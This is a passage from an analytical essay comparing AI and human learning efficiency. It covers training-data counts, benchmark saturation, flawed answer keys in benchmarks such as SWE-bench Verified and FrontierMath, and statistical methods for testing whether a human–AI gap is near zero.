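Comparisons of data usually start with language, because researchers have estimates for both humans and AI. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report on a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. They use an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech that the child overhears. This gives 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the organisers round up to 100 million.

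Current models train on far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its latest model family on more than 32 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, this is about 24 trillion words, or 240,000 times the BabyLM figure for a childhood. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also estimates that the largest language datasets contain tens of trillions of words and grow 3.7-fold each year. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much language as a child, which is now too low for the largest models.

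These numbers don't measure learning efficiency by themselves, because the learners end up with different skills. DeepSeek's data includes program code, mathematics, scientific papers and many languages, and no twelve-year-old knows all of that. Children also learn from what they see, touch and do, which a count of words leaves out. A better comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same level of skill.

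BabyLM comes closer to this. In its first round, the best models were trained on at most 100 million words, yet they beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions, in the competition's tests of grammar, language understanding and generalisation. Most of the extra data was evidently unnecessary for those skills. But developers could train their models on the same text as many times as they liked, and the organisers later found that submissions using more computation tended to score higher.

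The organisers have since limited repetition. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum of a billion words for the 100-million-word track, counting repeats, which is usually about ten passes through the data. The organisers think it implausible that a child hears every sentence hundreds of times. They don't limit computation, partly because they doubt that the models use more of it than a child's brain does. If they are right, a BabyLM model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears may use less computation than the child, even if it still knows less.

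Richer input hasn't helped so far. Gul and colleagues report that no submission to an earlier track for combined text and images beat the organisers' baselines. Perhaps pictures add little to language learning, or perhaps nobody has found a good way for these models to use them.

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from information in the prompt without further training, has proved hard to produce in models the size of the BabyLM models. An AI system needs something very like it to work out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game while playing. The ability to learn a game in few moves may therefore depend, at least with current methods, on having trained on far more data than a child hears.

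### Learning puzzles from scratch

Some researchers have tried to solve ARC puzzles with little data and no pretrained language model. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde, describes one such attempt, a small network trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The 67 cents covered both training and testing, so the cost was less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

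People recruited online solved an average of 64.2% of the same ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, so the network scored about 20 percentage points lower, but it cost far less than any paid human tester.

However, the network had some built-in knowledge. It encoded each cell's position as three coordinates, which gave it information about how a grid is laid out, a prior in Chollet's sense. Replacing these with a single coordinate reduced the score from 44% to 24%. The network also trained on copies of the puzzles with different colours and orientations. mvakde dislikes this and hopes to remove it, because the network learns from the copies that colour and direction usually don't matter.

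The network also trained on the examples from all the evaluation puzzles at once, which people can't do. When it had to train on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%. So part of its apparent efficiency came from sharing what it learned across puzzles.

A network can train on few different puzzles and still go through more examples than any person could. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) examines another small network, the Tiny Recursive Model, whose standard training takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples per step. That is about 576 million examples, nearly all of them repeats or altered copies, since the public ARC collections contain only a thousand or so puzzles each.

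ARC Prize's competition limits the computation an entry can use while it runs, but not the computation used to train it beforehand. Full training didn't fit within the limit, so the same work does most of it in advance and adapts the network during the competition.

### Little knowledge or few moves

On unfamiliar games, two AI systems were inefficient in opposite ways. StochasticGoose, built by a team from Tufa Labs, won the 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3. It was a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels by trying as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. It had little prior knowledge, so it had to learn almost everything by trial and error.

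Astra needed few trials but started with an enormous amount of knowledge. ARC-AGI-3's rules favour Astra because they count trials but not prior knowledge. If the comparison starts at birth, people need little data and few trials, since they hear at most some tens of millions of words in childhood and can still learn an unfamiliar game in minutes. But the human testers were adults with decades of experience, which the rules don't count either.

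### Whether pretraining should count

People who want to count pretraining can cite Chollet's formula, which counts a learner's prior knowledge against it. mvakde complains that ARC Prize's leaderboard shows the cost of running a model but not the cost of training it. The small network's 67 cents covered all of its training, while a language model's cost per task leaves out nearly all of the cost of training it.

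The opposing argument is that people don't arrive untrained either. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the testers had also grown up, gone to school and probably played video games. Counting all of Astra's past training but only twenty minutes for a tester would be a double standard. Pretraining also happens once and serves millions of users, so any single game's share of it is tiny.

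In a footnote to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet describes evolution as a low-bandwidth channel that can pass only a little information about the environment into the brain. The size of the genome supports him, because it limits how much knowledge of the world we can inherit genetically. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth at most two bits, so it holds no more than about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain.

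But a small amount of information can be very valuable. The instructions for building an excellent learner might be short and still have taken countless lives to find, just as a short mathematical proof can take centuries to find. Evolution's contribution is small if we measure the information it gives the learner, but it may be far larger than that of any pretraining run if we measure the search that produced that information.

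Chollet's formula counts only the information that the 24 trillion words left in the model and that helps with the task at hand. The size of the dataset therefore shows how much opportunity a model had to prepare, but not how much of the answer it already had. If nothing in Astra's training data helped with a particular game, training would add nothing to its priors for that game, but if the data included thousands of similar games, its priors could supply most of the solution.

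*ARC-AGI-3* argued in April 2026 that the difference was large in practice. It said that AI reasoning was tied to what a model knew about a field, while human reasoning was not. Astra's success on games that were supposed to lie outside its training weakens the claim about AI, but the evidence is limited because no one knows what Astra trained on. The claim about people also seems too strong, since someone who has never studied chemistry can reason much better about unfamiliar toys than about unfamiliar reactions.

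Childhood is harder to equate with pretraining than evolution is, because childhood can be measured. The largest training sets contain as many words as hundreds of thousands of childhoods. Counting childhood makes little difference to the energy comparison. At ARC Prize's figures of 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, running a brain for 18 years costs about $630, which is less than twice the price of one of Astra's games, even if the whole amount is charged to a single game. Counting all the money spent on childhood would change the comparison completely, because food, housing and schooling for 18 years cost far more than any test session.

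Much of the dispute is therefore about when to start measuring. Measuring from the first screen makes sense for predicting how a finished system will cope with a new problem, since its training is already complete by then. Measuring from before pretraining makes sense for judging whether the learning method itself is as good as a child's. A fair comparison has to start at a corresponding point for the human, which is birth if the model starts untrained.

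### No exchange rate between units

If one learner needs less of everything, it is more efficient whichever unit is used. Otherwise, the overall comparison depends on how much each resource is worth relative to the others. Nobody has shown how many dollars or words of data one saved move is worth, and the answer would differ between users. A robot that can break something with every wrong move should save moves even at great expense. A company answering millions of routine questions might prefer a cheap system that takes a few extra steps.

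ARC Prize's leaderboard plots scores against running costs, so nobody has to combine the two into one number. The chart would be more informative if it also showed training data and computation, but companies would have to disclose them.

The size of the gap in learning efficiency depends on the unit used to measure it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra matched the human baseline in number of moves on ARC-AGI-3's games. Running it on each game cost about nine or ten times as much as paying people to play until one of them finished, assuming people did as well on the semi-private games as on the public ones. Astra was probably less data-efficient than people by a factor of many thousands.

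## How a benchmark loses its power to separate systems

Whichever unit a comparison uses, it needs tasks on which the test-takers still differ. Sarvam-105B, a language model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, so no rival can beat it by more than 1.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of 2,500 questions, it scores 11.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected these figures and found no published MATH-500 scores for the four leading models it surveyed. MATH-500 can still show that Sarvam-105B is good at mathematics, but because of what statisticians call a ceiling effect, it can't measure how much better another model is.

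### What an easy item reveals

Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. An item is a single question or task. In the two-parameter version of the theory, the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

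The theory also gives the amount of information that an item provides about ability. A small increase in ability raises the chance of success at a rate of aP(1 − P). That is the signal. The noise is the luck in any single attempt, which has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives the item information:

a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The table assumes a = 1.

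| Chance of success | Item information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 | Rise in the chance of success from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 45 | 23 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 124 | 6 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 | 0.6 points |

An item that a system passes 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the system's ability as one it passes half the time. An item it passes 1% of the time is just as uninformative. This is why the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 were of little use for ranking the four models, and why they were also a poor guide to how far AI was behind people.

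High discrimination helps only when ability is near the item's difficulty. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1 when ability equals difficulty. Three units above that point, it gives less than a quarter as much. Designers face a similar trade-off for a whole test, as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test measures ability precisely, but only over a narrow range. Spreading out the difficulties widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier unless designers add more questions.

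This simple model treats every item as passed or failed. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, so two systems that finish every level can still differ in score until they reach the human baseline and the scoring caps take effect. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied widely across its six effort settings with the Standard harness but were almost equal with the Provider Adapter, because better memory had moved the model to the flat top of the curve.

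### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned the loss of separation between top models into a number. Their saturation index works as follows:

1. Take the five best scores on the benchmark, written as fractions, and call the highest s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of each of these two scores as √(s(1 − s)/√n), where n is the number of items.
3. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives the standard error of the difference.
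4. Divide s₁ − s₅ by that standard error and call the result R.
5. The index is exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the differences between the top five scores are well within the estimated noise, and close to 0 when the scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high starting at 0.7 and very high starting at 0.9.

On MATH-500, the top five scores analyzed ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, a spread of 1 point. The estimated standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so R, the ratio of the spread to that error, is about 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

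Step 2 divides by the square root of n instead of by n, as the ordinary standard error of a percentage does, and this makes the test seem much noisier. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. With the ordinary formula, the standard error for MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index would be about 0.14, which they would call low.

They tested how much this choice matters. The benchmarks' ranking changed little between the two versions (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

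In the published version, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts include what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, where scores bunch together below the ceiling. The index doesn't separate stagnation from saturation because it measures how tightly the scores bunch, not how close they are to the ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep answers out of training data, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%.

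### What goes with saturation

The study also compared saturation with the properties of each benchmark.

| Property | Finding | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated among those under two years old, 54.5% among those over five | The raw trend is not statistically significant |
| Number of items | Larger tests are less saturated | The index partly builds this in |
| Secret test data | No clear difference | Only four benchmarks were private |
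| Multiple-choice or open answers | No clear difference | None from age, which was similar in both groups |
| Questions built from templates | No clear difference | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |
| Several languages | Less saturated | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
| Written by experts | Less saturated at similar ages | Age may still explain part of the difference |

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties together, age and number of items had the most consistent associations with saturation. The result for number of items is weaker than it looks, because that number is part of the formula for the standard error, so a benchmark with more items gets a lower index even if its top five scores are the same. A larger test does measure more precisely, but the association doesn't show that AI systems take longer to improve on larger tests.

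Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping a benchmark private does not slow saturation. They had only four private benchmarks, which is too few to support that conclusion because only a very large difference would have stood out. Their explanation is still plausible, since developers can train for the type of task even when the test questions are private, as ARC Prize believes happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

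They name ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that remained unsaturated after long exposure. Its first version has since saturated, with ten entries sharing the top score of 98.5%. The top five scores are identical, so R is zero and the index is exactly 1.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) used a stricter test of saturation in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best model and the median model was less than 0.05 of the possible score range. Four benchmarks met this criterion: DecodingTrust Stereotype, CIVICS, BoolQ and IMDB. They excluded these four because a ranking based on such small differences would be unreliable.

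Four out of 56 is far fewer than 29 out of 60, but the two studies compared different models. Desai and colleagues included open models with half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so their median model was much weaker than the fifth-best model on a typical leaderboard. A test can be useless for choosing among the five best models and still rank a wide range of models quite well. Neither criterion includes human scores, so neither can show whether a benchmark still separates people from AI.

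### When the answer key is wrong

Desai and colleagues found a scoring mistake that lowers the practical ceiling of bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles. The instructions require a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 items they used, the correct answer is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions gets all 52 wrong, so it can score at most 94.8%. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52 items.

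More expensive benchmarks have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to repair real faults in published software, and automated tests check each repair. Three software engineers reviewed every candidate problem before OpenAI published the set of 500 in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 were materially flawed.

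In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working repairs. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that named the function differently failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

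About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, are flawed. If no model could pass them honestly, the practical ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score at the time had risen only six points in half a year, to 80.9%, so flawed problems accounted for most of the remaining room for improvement. The other 362 problems are less of a concern because o3 solved them consistently.

A model can exceed such a ceiling if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's history. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the original fixes. A flawed item may therefore still have high discrimination, in the terms of item response theory, but it partly measures what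 models remember rather than how well they program.

The share of failures that come from flawed items grows as models improve. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass. Those items account for a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, and five-sixths of the failures of a model that scores 94%. Studying a very strong model's failures therefore mostly reveals mistakes in the test rather than weaknesses in the model.

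Above the practical ceiling, a higher score can be a bad sign. If 3 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97%. To score 98%, a system has to match at least one of the wrong answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that the company has since audited this benchmark too.

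### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI maintains it, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%.

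| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 original problems had errors. If every error had caused the scoring to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% before the correction, and a model at that level would have seemed far from mastering the test.

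*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, the errors had not favoured any model much. A test with such errors can still rank AI systems while being badly wrong about how far they are from the top score, which matters more when measuring them against a fixed standard.

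Errors are easier to find in tasks that ordinary people can solve. ARC Prize can exclude impossible games just by requiring that at least two people finish each one. FrontierMath's designers can't test research problems on the general public, and few experts have days to spend on each problem. Comparing human and AI results on individual items also helps, because an item that no person or AI solves is more likely to be broken than one that only the AI fails.

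### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Researchers who want to follow AI progress over many years can't rely on a single benchmark, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as the item. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

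score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer estimates all three quantities together from the published results. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

The method depends on models that have taken more than one benchmark. This invented example assumes a slope of 1 for both benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark A, difficulty 0 | Benchmark B, difficulty 3 | Capability |
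|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| Z | 98% | 73% | 4 |

Models Y and Z score only three points apart on benchmark A, which is nearly saturated for them, but 23 points apart on benchmark B. Because Y, Z and a third model were all tested on both benchmarks, the results also show that B is three units harder than A. A newer model tested only on B can then be placed on the same scale as an older one tested only on A.

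The index can therefore still rank models after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as researchers keep adding harder ones. If the best models reached the top of all 41, the index would have the same problem as MATH-500. Errors in the benchmarks also affect the index. If flawed items limit scores on a benchmark to 84% in practice, a model that scores 81% is close to the ceiling, but a curve that rises to 100% places it well below the maximum and so underestimates its capability.

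Joining benchmarks makes sense only if they measure something in common, and there is good evidence that many do for language models. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked models in much the same order. A single ability also predicted the models' answers on both almost as well as two separate abilities did. But the study tested only language models, 53 in all. Abilities that rise together in systems with similar training need not rise together in people, who can learn quickly without knowing much chemistry.

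### No mark for human level

The numbers on the ECI scale have no meaning by themselves, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. In the example above, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20-point difference between them doesn't indicate where a person would fall on the scale.

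The FAQ does relate the scale to human work, through the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of this horizon. This gives some idea of what a five-point gain means, but no particular time horizon marks the point at which a model becomes as capable as a person.

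One could add people to the index as test-takers. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by drawing several levels of human performance as lines across a chart of AI models. But it calls placing people and AI on one axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

Suppose a person scores 95% on a set of unfamiliar games and 20% on a science exam, while an AI system scores 5% and 90%. With a slope of 1, the person is 5.9 units ahead on the games and the AI is 3.6 units ahead on the exam. No single pair of capability values, one for each, fits both results. If the index averaged the two differences, the person would be 1.2 units ahead. If it used nine such exams for every set of games, the AI would be 2.6 units ahead, even though neither had changed.

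Where human level falls on a single scale depends on which benchmarks researchers include. Researchers have built most benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another, not to sample everything people can learn. Tasks that are discriminating in Chollet's sense fit the scale worst.

The post tries four abilities instead of one, so human level becomes a set of four positions, and an AI system can be ahead on three and behind on the fourth. This makes a weakness easier to see, but the four abilities still come from results on existing benchmarks. If no benchmark tests a kind of learning, a system's weakness in it won't appear on any of the four scales.

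## What statistics can say about a gap near zero

Even a benchmark that tests the right kind of learning may have too few tasks to reveal a small gap. If people solve 92% of its games and an AI system solves 90%, the AI may be slightly worse at learning games, or the difference may be due to the particular games chosen. With enough tasks, a statistical test can show that the gap is smaller than an amount chosen in advance, but no test can show that it is exactly zero.

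### Absence of evidence

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Two things can differ even when a study finds no significant difference between them. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) illustrates this with a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800, so it had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result even if one treatment really was better by a worthwhile amount. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

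Treating a nonsignificant difference as a match would make it easiest for an AI to match people on the smallest benchmarks. If a person solves eight of ten games and an AI solves five, the difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show they are equally good.

### Shown, ruled out or undecided

A better approach is to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will count as no difference, before the test. The invented results below use a margin of 5 points. A positive gap means people did better.

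| Estimated gap | 95% interval | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | There is a gap |
| 0.5 points | −3 to 4 | Any gap is smaller than 5 points |
| 3 points | −4 to 10 | Undecided |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | There is a gap, but it is smaller than 5 points |

The third result is compatible with both no gap and a gap of 10 points. More tasks might settle whether there is a gap. Reporting only "no significant difference" would make the second and third results look the same.

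As the last row shows, a difference can be detectable and still small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares 12 models' scores in the two languages using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models had a detectable difference between languages on matched puzzles, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, so all 12 models counted as performing equivalently in the two languages.

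### Error bars on a solve rate

If a system solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its solve rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a system that solves 90% of 55 games, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/55), or about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is 90% plus or minus about 8 points.

Counting levels instead of games would make the result look more precise than it is. With at least six levels each, 55 games have at least 330 levels, and treating the levels as independent would shrink the error to about 3 points. But a player who gets stuck on level 2 also fails every later level, so the levels are far from independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a correction for related questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

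The simple formula also breaks down near 100%, where *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero. A system that solves all 55 games would have an interval of zero width, even though 55 games can't prove that it would never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks and found them too narrow when the benchmark was small. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 93.5% to 100% for 55 successes out of 55.

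RHAE scores need a different calculation because the score on each game can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Their standard error depends on how much scores vary between games, and the solve-rate formula gives roughly its maximum. For GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, the error is therefore at most about 13 points either way. ARC Prize published Astra's scores without error bars.

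All these intervals describe uncertainty about games outside the test. Miller's method assumes that the questions are a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. If we only want to know how Astra did on these 55 games, the choice of games adds no error, but the result still depends on luck during play and on who set the human baseline.

### Noise from people and repeated runs

Six of the 12 people who tried the game tr87 finished it, according to ARC Prize's human data. The 95% Wilson interval for the true solve rate runs from about 25% to 75%. Averaging over many games reduces this uncertainty, but less than it would if each game had different testers. Each person played several games, so an unusually good group of testers could raise the solve rates on many games at once.

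*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict individual people's beliefs, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from its 54 participants and recalculating the results. On one task, the models' intervals reached no higher than 72.7, while the human interval started at 80.9, a clear gap. On the other task, the intervals overlapped, so the paper does not claim a gap. The human interval came from only 13 participants, who repeated the test after two weeks.

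The baseline for moves can be even more fragile. Suppose only three people finish a level, in 60, 90 and 140 moves. ARC-AGI-3's rule makes the baseline 90 moves, so an AI that takes 120 moves scores 56%. If the person who took 60 moves had been absent, the baseline would have been 140 moves, and the same AI would have scored the maximum of 115%. Testing the AI again can't correct an unrepresentative human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report the statistical uncertainty of their human baselines, which would make this problem easier to see.

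AI results also vary from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Miller separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of test questions. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging two runs then reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

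An AI that keeps no memory between runs can play the same game for the first time on every run, while a person can do so only once. Researchers can therefore measure how much luck affects an AI's first attempt, but they can't easily separate a person's luck from their ability.

Choosing the best of several runs biases the score upward. Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter was the highest of six scores, one for each effort setting. The high setting may really be the best, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. A new run at the same setting would be a fairer test.

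### The smallest detectable difference

Before running a test, researchers can calculate the smallest gap it could reliably detect. The usual standard for reliability is an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power. By that standard, the smallest detectable gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power.

When people and AI attempt the same tasks, the standard error should be calculated from the difference between their scores on each task, because this removes the noise from some tasks being harder for both. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, or 30 points, which is also the standard deviation of pass-or-fail results at a 90% solve rate. With 55 games, the standard error is 0.3/√55, or about 4 points, and the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points. With all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3,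 the smallest detectable difference is about 7 points. A real gap of 3 points would usually go undetected in either case.

Running each question several times helps when most of the noise comes from the models. In an example comparing two models on 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten runs per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

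### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no gap and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a gap at least as large as the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common method, which uses two one-sided tests:

1. Choose a margin *m* before collecting the data.
2. Measure the average difference between people and AI, and its standard error.
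3. Test whether the data rule out the AI being *m* or more behind.
4. Test whether they also rule out its being *m* or more ahead.
5. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

If the true gap is zero, the number of paired tasks needed is approximately

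*n* = ((*z*α + *z*β/2) × *SD*/*m*)²

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the differences. For a 5% error rate, *z*α is 1.645. For 80% power, *z*β/2 is 1.282, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time. The test can fail in at most 20% of attempts, and this allowance is split equally between failing to rule out a deficit and failing to rule out a lead.

With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives (2.927 × 0.3/0.05)², or about 310 tasks. The table shows how the number changes with the margin and the standard deviation.

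| Margin | Tasks if SD is 0.2 | Tasks if SD is 0.3 | Tasks if SD is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 34 | 77 | 210 |
| 5 points | 140 | 310 | 860 |
| 2 points | 860 | 1,900 | 5,400 |
| 1 point | 3,400 | 7,700 | 21,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. At a standard deviation of 0.3, all 135 ARC-AGI-3 games would support a margin of about 7.6 points, and the 55 semi-private games would support one of about 12 points. A 2-point margin would require about 14 times as many games as ARC-AGI-3 has. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games to produce its 135, so at the same rate it would need to test nearly 6,000 candidates to reach a 2-point margin.

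These figures are optimistic because they assume a true gap of exactly zero. If the AI is 2 points behind, the test has to distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 5, which takes about 620 tasks instead of 310.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies equivalence testing to models shrunk to make them cheaper to run. In one comparison, two shrunken versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, each solving some that the other failed. Singh calculates that showing the gap is under 2 points would take 2,730 problems. His formula allows each of the two one-sided tests a 20% chance of failing, which gives only about 60% power when the true gap is zero. Lakens's formula allows 10% for each and requires about 3,780 problems.

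Disagreements like these also show why an average gap near zero isn't enough to meet Chollet's criterion, which depends on the largest gap. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between original and shrunken models. In 145 of them, the two models had the same total score, but in 128 of those 145 they had solved different problems.

An equivalence test can't support a gap of exactly zero. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) suggests Bayes factors for researchers who want to test for the absence of any effect. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a gap of exactly zero and a specified range of other gaps. The result depends on that range, so this method also requires a judgement about which gaps are plausible. For people and AI, a gap of exactly zero is so unlikely that an equivalence test is probably more useful.

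### The rule of three

Averages give little information about how many discriminating tasks remain, but when a search finds none, a simple rule puts an upper bound on their share. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share *q* of all tasks are discriminating, the chance of drawing 135 tasks and finding none is (1 − *q*)¹³⁵. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.2%, or 3/135. So if an AI system meets no discriminating task among 135, one can say with 95% confidence that at most about 2.2% of tasks in the wider population are discriminating. That could still be 220 tasks in a population of 10,000. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 tasks, none of them discriminating.

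The rule holds only if the tasks are a random sample from a defined population. ARC Prize's designers chose their games deliberately, and there is no list of all the tasks ordinary people can learn, so nobody could sample them at random.

The direction of this bias is unclear. A clean pass on games chosen to be hard for AI might be more impressive than one on random tasks, but the games' format might exclude whole classes of tasks that distinguish humans from AI. The 2.2% limit doesn't account for either possibility.

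If a program generated games at random, the games it could produce would form a population, and the rule of three would apply to it. The resulting limit would cover only those games, which might be a small and repetitive part of what people can learn.

### Passing through zero

AI systems can keep improving past human level, so the gap can shrink to zero and then reopen in their favor. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used about half as many moves as the human baseline, which put it far enough ahead on this measure that no equivalence test was needed.

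The period in which a benchmark can't show whether people or AI are ahead may be short. Suppose an AI's average score relative to people improves by 10 points a month, and the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of at least 7 points. The AI would go from 7 points behind to 7 points ahead in about six weeks. If a company released one model before those six weeks and the next one after, both models' scores would be detectably different from people's. With an improvement of 1 point a month, the uncertain period would last 14 months.

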